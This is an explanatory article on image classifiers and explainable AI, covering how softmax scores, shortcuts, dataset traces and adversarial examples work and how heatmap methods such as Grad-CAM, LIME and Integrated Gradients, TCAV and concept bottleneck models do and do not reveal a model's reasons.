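# Explaining image classifiers to the public: why their predictions are hard to read, and what that means for trust and for finding bias

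## How does an image classifier reach a prediction, and why can people not read it?

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a score for each of a set of labels. Phones use classifiers to sort photographs, and hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans. Nearly all are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Neural networks took over the field after 2012, when one called AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, 2025).

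Image classifiers have become much more accurate since then, but their predictions still don't come with explanations that a person could follow and dispute. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to provide them. The way a classifier computes a prediction helps explain why this is difficult.

### From pixels to percentages

To classify a photograph of a husky standing in snow, software first shrinks it to a standard size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so at that size the model's only input is 150,528 numbers.

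These numbers pass through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, a layer slides a small grid of weights over the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the results. If three neighbouring pixels have brightness 10, 10 and 200, and the weights are −1, 0 and 1, the sum is 190, which marks a jump from dark to light. Over an even patch of snow, the same weights give roughly 0. The pattern that a calculation responds to is called a feature, and the part of the network that does the calculation is called a unit. The next layer combines the previous layer's results. Edges may combine into fur, and fur into something like an ear, but training does not require a network to build parts that people would recognise. A vision transformer, the newer design, cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and mixes information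 between them, even when they are far apart.

For each label, the last layer multiplies the final features by a separate set of weights and adds the results to get a score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, scores of 2 for husky, 1 for wolf and 0 for cat become about 67%, 24% and 9%.

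husky: e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 67%

The same calculation gives wolf about 24% and cat 9%. During training, a program compares percentages like these with the correct label for each image, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the correct label's percentage.

The 67% depends only on how far the husky score lies ahead of the other scores on the list, so it is neither a reason for the prediction nor a measure of how good the reasons were. Removing "cat" from the list raises husky to 73%, though the photograph is the same. A picture of a teapot would also get shares of husky, wolf and cat that add up to 100%. People can't assume that two in three such predictions are right unless somebody has checked the percentages against results. The 67% also does not show what produced the husky score of 2, which might have been the ears, the fur, a harness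 or the snow. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave ResNet-50, a standard network, a picture of a cat whose surface they had replaced with elephant skin. The network classified it as "Indian elephant", at 63.9%.

### Face matching, and models that answer in words

Face matching compares a face image with stored ones and returns those whose similarity score passes a threshold. A network turns each face into a list of numbers, generally several hundred, and the system measures how similar two lists are. One common measure treats the lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (0, 5), it is 0.80. If (3, 4) is the face being searched for, a threshold of 0.9 returns only (4, 3) as a candidate, while a threshold of 0.75 returns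 both stored faces. Someone has to choose the threshold, and in a police search that choice affects how many wrong people the system returns.

A similarity score of 0.96, like the earlier 67%, does not show what it is based on. It could reflect the eyes, the lighting or the camera. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 general-purpose networks that turn images into lists of numbers. One was a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. Of the ten stored photographs that CLIP placed closest to a given one, 70% on average came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 53% for a vision transformer that had learned from labels alone. The study did not test face-matching systems, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to them.

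A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in words. Typically, an image network turns the image into lists of numbers, an adapter converts these into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer piece by piece. The reader gets a sentence instead of a percentage, but that sentence may depend more on the text in the training data than on the picture. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 such models on pairs of synthetic images that were identical except that one showed an unusual number of some part. Counting accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people stayed near a perfect score. Most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. Redirecting the models' attention to the relevant region moved their answers towards the image, which shows that they had been underusing the visual evidence available to them.

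### Too many numbers

Anyone who has the weights could in principle repeat every step of the husky prediction on paper. The first obstacle is the number of weights. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters, which are the weights and other settings that training fixes. Reading them aloud at one per second would take about ten months. The vision-language models in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which researchers commonly use to study how such models work inside, have 3 to 10 billion parameters. Reading out the smallest model's parameters at the same rate would take about 95 years.

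Making a network larger does not seem to make its units easier to interpret, although there was some hope that having more units would let each one do a more clearly defined job. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with more than 1,900 people and nine models of 6.8 to 89 million parameters. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that barely activated it, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better with larger models than with the smallest, which was then nearly ten years old, and their scores dropped steeply when the new images produced less extreme activations.

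The 80% figure overstated how well people could read the units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reran the task with nearly uninformative examples in place of the strongly activating ones, and participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50, apparently by ruling out what the unit did not respond to. The paper's own tests on more recent models, described below, give no sign that better-performing models are easier to read.

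### Features without names

A smaller network would not be readable either, because its units do not correspond to things that people have words for. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. For example, two units might have to represent three features. Stripes add 1 to unit A, fur adds 1 to unit B, and wheels add 1 to both. A reading of 1 on both units could then mean either wheels or striped fur, and a person could not tell which by looking at either unit alone. Real networks do this with thousands of features.

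Researchers try to undo the mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the units' activity using a few features from a large dictionary. This helped in a small automated pilot in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), where the success rate for interpreting a randomly chosen item was 28% for single units and 74% for dictionary features. It is less clear whether people can read these features. Colin and colleagues extracted dictionary features from six vision transformers and showed each feature to participants through example images and heatmaps (overlays marking where it was active). Some participants then clicked where they thought the feature would appear in a new image, while others described it in words. The analysis covered 377 people.

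On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, a conventional classifier scored 86. CLIP and DINOv3, a recent model from Meta, scored about 80, and two other widely used models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, scored about 71. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but they also agreed with one another least about those features. A feature that people name confidently and wrongly is arguably worse than one they cannot name, though six models are too few to establish much about causes. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026) still describes the evidence on whether people can read sparse-autoencoder features as inconclusive.

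### Cues that people overlook

Training rewards a classifier for using any cue that correlates with the label. A cue that isn't part of what the label means is called a shortcut. For example, a well-known classifier that told huskies from wolves relied on snow in the photos. People can spot snow, but they don't notice some other cues that classifiers use.

For years, texture was the favourite example. The elephant-skinned cat came from a set of 1,280 images, each combining the outline of one object with the surface of another. Among answers that matched either the outline or the surface, people's answers matched the outline 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50's only 22.1%. After the network was retrained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its answers matched the outline 81% of the time, so its preference for texture came at least partly from the training images rather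 than its design.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes this reading of the 2018 results. In the 2018 images, the texture filled the background as well as the object, and people answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have pushed them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds that removing texture from the background alone raises a network's apparent preference for shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. When they smoothed out the texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. The same network with modern training kept 62%, and CLIP kept about as much as people. So the general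 claim that networks are biased towards texture does not hold, at least for everyday photographs, though networks for satellite images do rely on texture. Older networks did depend on small local detail far more than people do, but many newer ones depend on it less.

A classifier can also use the background of an image. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) reports a test on a standard collection of face photographs in which the network received only a 20 by 20 pixel square from the top left corner of each. It still sorted the photographs far better than chance, without needing the face. The fault lies in the photographs, so a newer network trained on them would encounter the same background cues. Surroundings also affect current models. *CounterCount* reports that breaking up the visual context made models rely more on what the image showed.

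The hardest cues to notice are faint statistical traces of how an image was made. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) took photographs from three huge web collections and asked which collection each came from. Twenty machine-learning researchers volunteered for the task, 14 of them with computer vision experience, and they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. Eighteen scored between 40% and 50%, and those with computer vision experience did no better than the rest. A network scored 84.7%. Liu and He also blurred the images, added noise and shrank them, and the network's accuracy held up fairly well. They concluded that it was using more than low-level traces, but they could not say what.

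Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, offer a more mundane explanation. The collections differ in the original size of their images, and shrinking a large photograph to the standard size leaves different marks from shrinking a small one. They trained networks on only the difference between each photograph and a copy they had shrunk and re-enlarged. They also grouped the images by content, using software that had no information about which collection each image came from.

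| Who or what sorted the images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| 20 people, average (Liu and He) | 45.4% |
| Network with 7,000 parameters (Liu and He) | 72.4% |
| Network with 27 million parameters (Liu and He) | 84.7% |
| Networks trained on resizing residue only (Saleknia and Sabokrou) | 88.5–89.4% |
| Grouping by content, no collection labels (Saleknia and Sabokrou) | 47.0% |

The residue still contains some fine detail of the photograph, and grouping without labels is a weaker method than training with them, so content may contribute more than the bottom row suggests. But when the two researchers fed the networks meaningless computer-made textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in one of the collections, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to that collection. The 7,000-parameter result also shows that even a small model can rely on something its makers cannot identify.

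Newer models also carry such traces. Ramos and colleagues recovered the strength of JPEG compression from the number lists of CLIP-type models with over 80% accuracy, and showed that the traces can make a label more or less likely to be correct. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* that six large models from OpenAI and Meta are generally not robust to ordinary edits such as compression and brightness changes.

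An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered, often invisibly, to exploit this sensitivity and make the model get it wrong. This works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose the wolf score were a plain weighted sum of the 150,528 input numbers, with weights averaging 0.001 in size. If somebody shifts every input by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. The wolf score goes from 1 to 2.5 and overtakes the husky score, although the photograph looks the same. Real networks are not plain sums, so attackers take many small steps and recompute the best direction after each. In 2025, Fox and colleagues used this method on two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and it lowered the accuracy of both.

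### People expect a machine to see as they do

The remaining cause is people's expectation that an image classifier works the way human vision does, which *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) calls cognitive anthropomorphism. Glasgow et al. (2022) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which participants watched a classifier over several rounds but did not get better at predicting its performance. The participants also attributed features of their own eyesight to it.

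People may expect an AI system to judge as a person would, even after being told that it does not. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants scenes beside railway tracks in which a simulated detector had highlighted the people it found. A video explained that the detector's only task was to find people and that it could not judge danger. Even so, where people stood in relation to the tracks affected the ratings most. Something similar happened with a language model. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and their predictions were closer to what people choose than to what the model chose.

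The 2019 experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, however, found that people could reliably anticipate the labels machines give even to images designed to fool the machines, including images that look like television static. People therefore have some useful intuition about classifiers, but it fails where the machine's errors are unlike human ones. Greater accuracy does not remove those cases. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found consistent differences from human perception even in models that were more accurate than people overall.

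### Which bias, and an explanation of what?

"Bias" has two meanings in this field that are easy to confuse. A shortcut is a cue that appeared with the label in the training images but is not what the label means. A group disparity is a systematic difference in error rates between groups of people. The wolf classifier that relies on snow has a shortcut but no group disparity, since it does not classify people. A face matcher that wrongly matches 1% of men and 5% of women has a group disparity, whatever cues it uses. A shortcut can cause a disparity, for instance when the misleading cue is more common in photographs of one group. Liu and He make a related distinction for datasets, noting that a collection of indoor furniture may be mostly free of social bias and still be a very poor sample of the world.

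Explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model call for different evidence. An explanation of one prediction shows why a particular photograph got its label, and it might reveal that the snow mattered. Finding a disparity between groups requires counting errors over many people, so no single prediction can reveal it. An explanation of a whole model describes how the model behaves in general or what its parts compute, but it may not explain an individual prediction. Saleknia and Sabokrou worked out what their networks mostly relied on, but the deciding cue for any one photograph could still have been something else.

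## What does a heatmap explanation show?

A heatmap, or saliency map, marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a prediction. On the husky photograph, a heatmap might colour the ears and muzzle red and leave the snow blue, and most people would conclude that the classifier recognised the dog by its face. Whether they would be right depends on the method used to compute the colours. The six main methods measure different things, although their heatmaps can look similar.

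All six methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a model that was already trained without regard to explanation. In the formulas below, S is the score for one label before softmax, such as the 2 for husky, and xᵢ is one of the 150,528 input numbers. Most methods start from this raw score rather than the percentage, which also depends on the other labels' scores, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013).

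### Gradients

The simplest method measures how fast the score would change if one input number changed very slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, written ∂S/∂xᵢ. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest of each pixel's three gradients:

heat at a pixel = max over red, green and blue of |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A single backward pass through the network computes every gradient, so the method is very fast. The bright pixels are the ones where a small change would move the score most, but they did not necessarily produce the score. The map also leaves out the gradients' signs, so a viewer cannot tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the label's score.

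Gradient maps tend to look speckled. A variant called SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their maps. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches plain gradient maps but warns about the speckle.

A more serious problem arises where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output depends only on x. Similarly, a husky's ears could be so clear that changing them slightly doesn't affect the score, and a gradient map would leave them dark.

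### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved this by collecting gradients along a path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, usually solid black, and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the photograph. It averages each input's gradient over the steps, then multiplies the average by how far that input moved:

heatᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

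Here α runs from 0 (black image) to 1 (photograph), and the integral is the average gradient along the path. In the one-input example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1. The input now gets credit for the whole rise in the output. With many inputs, the credits add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. In practice, 20 to 300 steps give a good approximation of the integral.

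The choice of baseline affects the heatmap. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph does not change along the path, so the first factor is zero and the pixel gets no credit. A husky's black nose would stay dark on the heatmap even if the network relied on it. With a white baseline, the nose could get credit, but pure white snow could not.

Reasonable methods can also divide credit differently. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. An older method from economics, which switches the inputs on one after the other and averages over both orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

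### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion is easier to explain to a non-expert. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position:

heat at a region = f(x) − f(x with that region covered)

Here f is the output being explained, which in these examples is the probability of the correct label. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature in a late layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. So a part of the image can produce strong activity inside a network without having the most influence on the label.

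A heatmap made by covering one region at a time can miss redundant cues. Suppose the probability of "husky" is 0.9 when at least one ear is visible and 0.2 when neither is. Covering either ear alone changes nothing, because the other is still visible, so the map shows no heat on either ear. If the classifier instead needed both ears, covering either one would lower the probability by 0.7. The heat on the two ears would then add up to 1.4, although covering both would lower the probability by only 0.7.

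LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, hides many combinations of regions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Software divides the image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple sum that predicts the classifier's output from the patches left visible:

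g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is grey. The software chooses the weights w that minimize the total of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original more closely. The heatmap shows the patches with the largest weights. For image classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten.

In the example where one ear is enough, LIME gives each ear a weight of 0.35 when all four combinations count equally in the fit, so it detects the cue that occlusion missed. But each ear also gets a weight of 0.35 when the classifier needs both ears. The weights do not show which rule the classifier follows, because LIME adds them up, and a sum cannot express "either" or "both".

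LIME also cannot identify a feature that does not fit in a patch. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so switching patches on and off cannot explain the prediction. Both methods can also mislead because a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in ordinary training data. The score may fall because the image has become strange rather than because the hidden part mattered.

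### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the score. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treated the score as a quantity to distribute. The output unit starts with all of it and divides it among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. Those units do the same, layer by layer, until the whole score has reached the pixels:

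share passed from unit k to unit i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Rₖ is the amount unit k distributes, aᵢ is the activity of unit i, wᵢₖ is the weight connecting them, and the denominator is the sum of the contributions from all units that feed into k. If a husky score of 2 came from two units, one contributing 3 and the other −1, the first would receive 2 × 3/2 = 3 and the second 2 × (−1)/2 = −1, which still add up to 2. A negative share marks evidence against the label, so a full heatmap of this kind needs two colours.

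The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to only 0.1, and dividing by that sum would split the same score of 2 into 60 and −58. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) gives a common remedy, adding a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero. Bach and colleagues also warned that many ways of sharing out the score preserve the total, and some give results that make no sense. A map can therefore be misleading even when its numbers add up correctly.

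### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM does not try to give every pixel its own number. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with the last convolutional layer, whose features tend to resemble parts of objects and still have a rough position in the image. The grid that records how strongly one feature responds at each position is a feature map, written Aₖ. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, adds the weighted maps and drops the negative results:

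weight αₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all cells of the map

heatmap = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps, each a 2×2 grid, one responding to fur and the other to a dog harness. Fur raises the husky score, with a weight of 0.5, and the harness lowers it, with a weight of −0.2, perhaps because few huskies in the training photographs wore one.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
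|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur map | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Harness map | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 × fur − 0.2 × harness | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| After dropping negatives | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The finished heatmap is bright at the bottom right and half as bright at the top left. The top right had a stronger effect than the top left, but it counted against the label, so on the map it looks the same as empty background. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because maps that kept them sometimes highlighted other objects too. They also showed that reversing the signs of the gradients produces a second map, of the regions that counted against the label, though nothing in the usual map shows that it exists. In this example, the second map has values of 0.6 at the top right and 0.2 at the bottom left.

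Averaging the gradients also loses information. The weight of 0.5 for fur could be the average of gradients of 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 in the four cells. HiResCAM, a later variant that Sarpong and Commey describe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead. The fur at the top left then gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the fur at the bottom right gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the two patches count equally.

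Real maps are larger but still coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer had 14 by 14 cells, and software enlarges the resulting map to the size of the photograph. The soft edges of a Grad-CAM blob come from this enlargement, not from the outline of what the network detected. Software also usually scales the colours so that each map's highest value is the brightest, which can make a weak response look as vivid as a strong one.

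Grad-CAM can draw a heatmap for any label, including one to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The probability for the dog's breed fell to about 1 in 10²⁰, yet the map for that breed still highlighted the dog. They presented this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust, but it also means that a heatmap highlighting a dog is no evidence that the network classified the picture as a dog.

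### Heatmaps for vision transformers

Four of the methods work on vision transformers without changes. Occlusion and LIME need only the model's outputs, while gradients and Integrated Gradients work on any network for which software can compute gradients. To use Grad-CAM, researchers treat the transformer's grid of image patches as the cells of the feature maps. However, the transformer mixes information between patches, so by the final layers the numbers stored for one patch may partly represent another part of the picture.

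A transformer's attention weights set how much information each patch takes from every other patch, and they are also easy to display as a heatmap over the image. But the raw attention maps in *Show and Tell* (2025) often included background outside the object. Sarpong and Commey cite the deeper objection that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, so the weights are not enough to identify the reasons for it.

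A method called attention rollout combines the weights from all layers by multiplying them:

rollout = (A₁ + I)/2 × (A₂ + I)/2 × …

In this formula, A₁ is the table of attention weights in the first layer, and I stands for the information each patch carries over from itself. The formula doesn't include a label, so plain rollout gives the same map for "husky" as for "wolf". Relevance propagation for transformers avoids this by passing one label's score back through the attention layers and the rest of the network.

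*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on each of four models. In its test of how well the maps picked out what separates a label from a close rival, an extension of Integrated Gradients came first on all four models. Three of the paper's four authors had helped develop that method, so the result needs independent confirmation. Grad-CAM came second on both convolutional networks, but its adapted version came last on both transformers, where relevance propagation came second. Grad-CAM's drop is harder to attribute to the authors' interests, and it suggests that a method's record on older networks is a poor guide to its value on newer ones.

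When a model answers in words, the starting score can be the score for a word or an answer. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a 2016 system about the colour of a fire hydrant and drew a map for each possible answer. The map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

### The question behind the map

A gradient map shows which pixels would change the score if altered slightly. An occlusion map shows which regions would lower the score if covered while the rest of the image stayed in place. Neither shows which regions would be enough on their own to produce the label. Finding those regions requires removing as much of the image as possible without losing the label, and *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an earlier technique that produces simplified images in this way. In the first of the ear examples,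 either ear is enough, so neither is needed. An occlusion map would leave both ears dark, while the reduced image would keep one of them.

Viewers often also want to know why the model chose one label rather than another. Elisha and colleagues classify such questions by whether they concern a label by itself or in comparison with an alternative, and by whether they concern a single label or a group of labels.

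| | Single label | Group of labels |
|---|---|---|
| By itself | Why a husky? | Why a dog? |
| Compared with an alternative | Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | Why a dog and not a cat? |

Most heatmap methods address only "Why a husky?". The other three questions need a different starting score. For a comparison, Elisha and colleagues replace S with the difference between two scores and keep the negative values. For a group, they add up the scores of its members.

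In the worked example, suppose that the fur map also has a weight of 0.5 for "wolf", while the harness map has a weight of −0.4 because wolves almost never wear one. Subtracting the wolf weights from the husky weights leaves 0 for fur and 0.2 for the harness. The map for "Why a husky and not a wolf?" is therefore 0.6 at the top right, 0.2 at the bottom left and zero elsewhere. The fur highlighted in the ordinary heatmap played no part in the choice between the two animals, which depended on the harness that the ordinary heatmap had removed.

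These numbers are identical to those in the earlier map of evidence against "husky". The same picture can therefore show either what counted against "husky" or why the classifier chose "husky" rather than "wolf", and a viewer would need a caption to know which.

The confusion arises with real images too. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a prediction by Google's Inception network. Given a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar, the network assigned a probability of 0.32 to "electric guitar" and 0.24 to "acoustic guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard, and the researchers concluded that this was why the network had picked the electric guitar. But acoustic guitars also have fretboards, so the highlighted patch is a good explanation of why the network predicted some kind of guitar, but not of why it gave "electric guitar" the higher probability.

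### Where, but not what

For non-experts, the most important limit of a heatmap is that it shows where something mattered but not what it was. Every method described here produces one number, or at most a colour, for each place in the image. A bright patch on a face could reflect skin tone, lighting, pose, expression or a pair of glasses. The heatmap could be identical whether the system reacted to a shadow on someone's cheek or to the colour of their skin, a difference that matters greatly to the person in the photograph.

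A bird classifier's label often depends on colour or on the shape of a small part. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that heatmaps for different species usually point to the head or upper body and look almost the same. A birdwatcher would learn from them that the model used the bird's head, but not whether it relied on the colour, the texture or the shape of the beak.

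People tend to fill this gap with their own knowledge. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the Grad-CAM maps were bright on faces and hairstyles. They concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype. This was very likely correct, but the map alone could not establish it, since a face also shows age and hair might be tucked under a surgical cap. The stronger evidence was that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men, 93% of the nurses were women, and the network mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors.

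When people have no such evidence, heatmaps may tell them very little about what caused a prediction. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts had mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A later review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), is compatible with this result but more positive. It concludes that heatmaps can help people understand a model's errors if the causes are tied to a location, but are of little use by themselves if knowing the location does not reveal the cause.

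The wolf classifier that relied on snow is a favourable case for heatmaps. Snow occupies its own part of the photograph, and hardly anything else there could explain the label, so a highlighted patch of background reveals the cue. Fine detail in a heatmap sometimes helps too. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the method gave positive credit to the rims of the lesions and negative credit to their interiors, which suggested that the network was using the boundaries. However, a reader needs to know what a lesion looks like to interpret such a map.

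Other cues have no location at all, such as a sepia tint or the traces of compression and resizing that networks can detect throughout an image. A heatmap of a prediction based on such a cue will still highlight some part of the image, and if that happens to be the main object, the explanation will look sensible. The 2024 review suggests combining heatmaps with explanations based on concepts, meaning properties that people can name, such as "striped" or "red beak".

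## What other forms can an explanation take?

A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered to the prediction, but the viewer has to guess what about that part mattered. Other forms of explanation try to show this with a named concept, a matching training photograph, an altered image or a sentence. Some, like heatmaps, describe a finished model. Others require engineers to build an interpretable-by-design model, whose own steps serve as the explanation.

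### Testing a classifier for stripes

Networks spread features over many units. Whenever stripes appear, the activity of a whole layer in a zebra classifier may shift in a consistent direction, even if no single unit represents stripes. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures whether moving the layer's activity in that direction raises the zebra score.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced the method in 2017. An analyst collects photographs of striped things along with some random photographs and runs them all through the network. The activity of one layer gives a list of numbers for each photograph. A simple classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped lists from the random ones, and the direction at right angles to that boundary stands for "striped". The analyst then combines this direction, v, with the gradients g, which show how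 the zebra score responds to each unit in the layer:

sensitivity = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …

Suppose the layer has two units and "striped" is the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the gradients for one zebra photograph are 2 and −1, the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. For a second photograph with gradients of −1 and 0.5, the sensitivity is −0.2, so the same step would lower the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. If 80 out of 100 are positive, the TCAV score is 0.8. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that only slightly raises the zebra score for every photograph would still get a TCAV score of 1.

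Any set of photographs produces a direction, even a set chosen at random. Analysts therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard a concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5. This check removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of a Google network.

A TCAV score is easy to read, but the person who runs the test has to think of the right concept first. An analyst who doesn't suspect that a classifier relies on snow won't collect the pictures of snow needed to test for it. The analyst also names the concept, but the direction reflects whatever the chosen photographs have in common, so the two may not match. When the researchers ranked pictures of stripes by how close they were to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the CEOs in the photographs wore suits.

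TCAV is most useful to people who already know what the classifier should rely on. A network for grading diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade, and the doctor who reviewed the results wanted the model to give that aneurysm less weight. TCAV also did well in the experiment where 50 people reading heatmaps barely beat guessing, since its scores closely tracked which cue the networks used. However, the participants never saw those scores, so the experiment doesn't show that non-experts would understand them better than heatmaps. A TCAV score also describes a whole label, so it can't be used to explain to someone why the classifier gave that label to their photograph.

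### Concepts as a step in the computation

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from an image, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one model that graded arthritis in knee X-rays using 10 concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and another that identified 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as the final answers, so preparing them takes a lot of work.

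In the husky example, a tiny bottleneck model might score an image on three concepts, each from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The model then multiplies each score by one weight for "husky" and another for "wolf".

| Concept | Score | Husky weight | Wolf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curled tail | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue eyes | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Long legs | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |

The husky score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2, and the wolf score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. With only these two labels, softmax gives husky 40%, so the model predicts "wolf". A viewer can see that the low tail score caused the mistake. If the tail is curled, the viewer can change its score to 1, which raises the husky score to 3.0 and its percentage to 80%. Heatmaps don't allow this kind of correction. The viewer can also use the table to make statements such as "if the model had scored the tail as curled, it would have predicted a husky".

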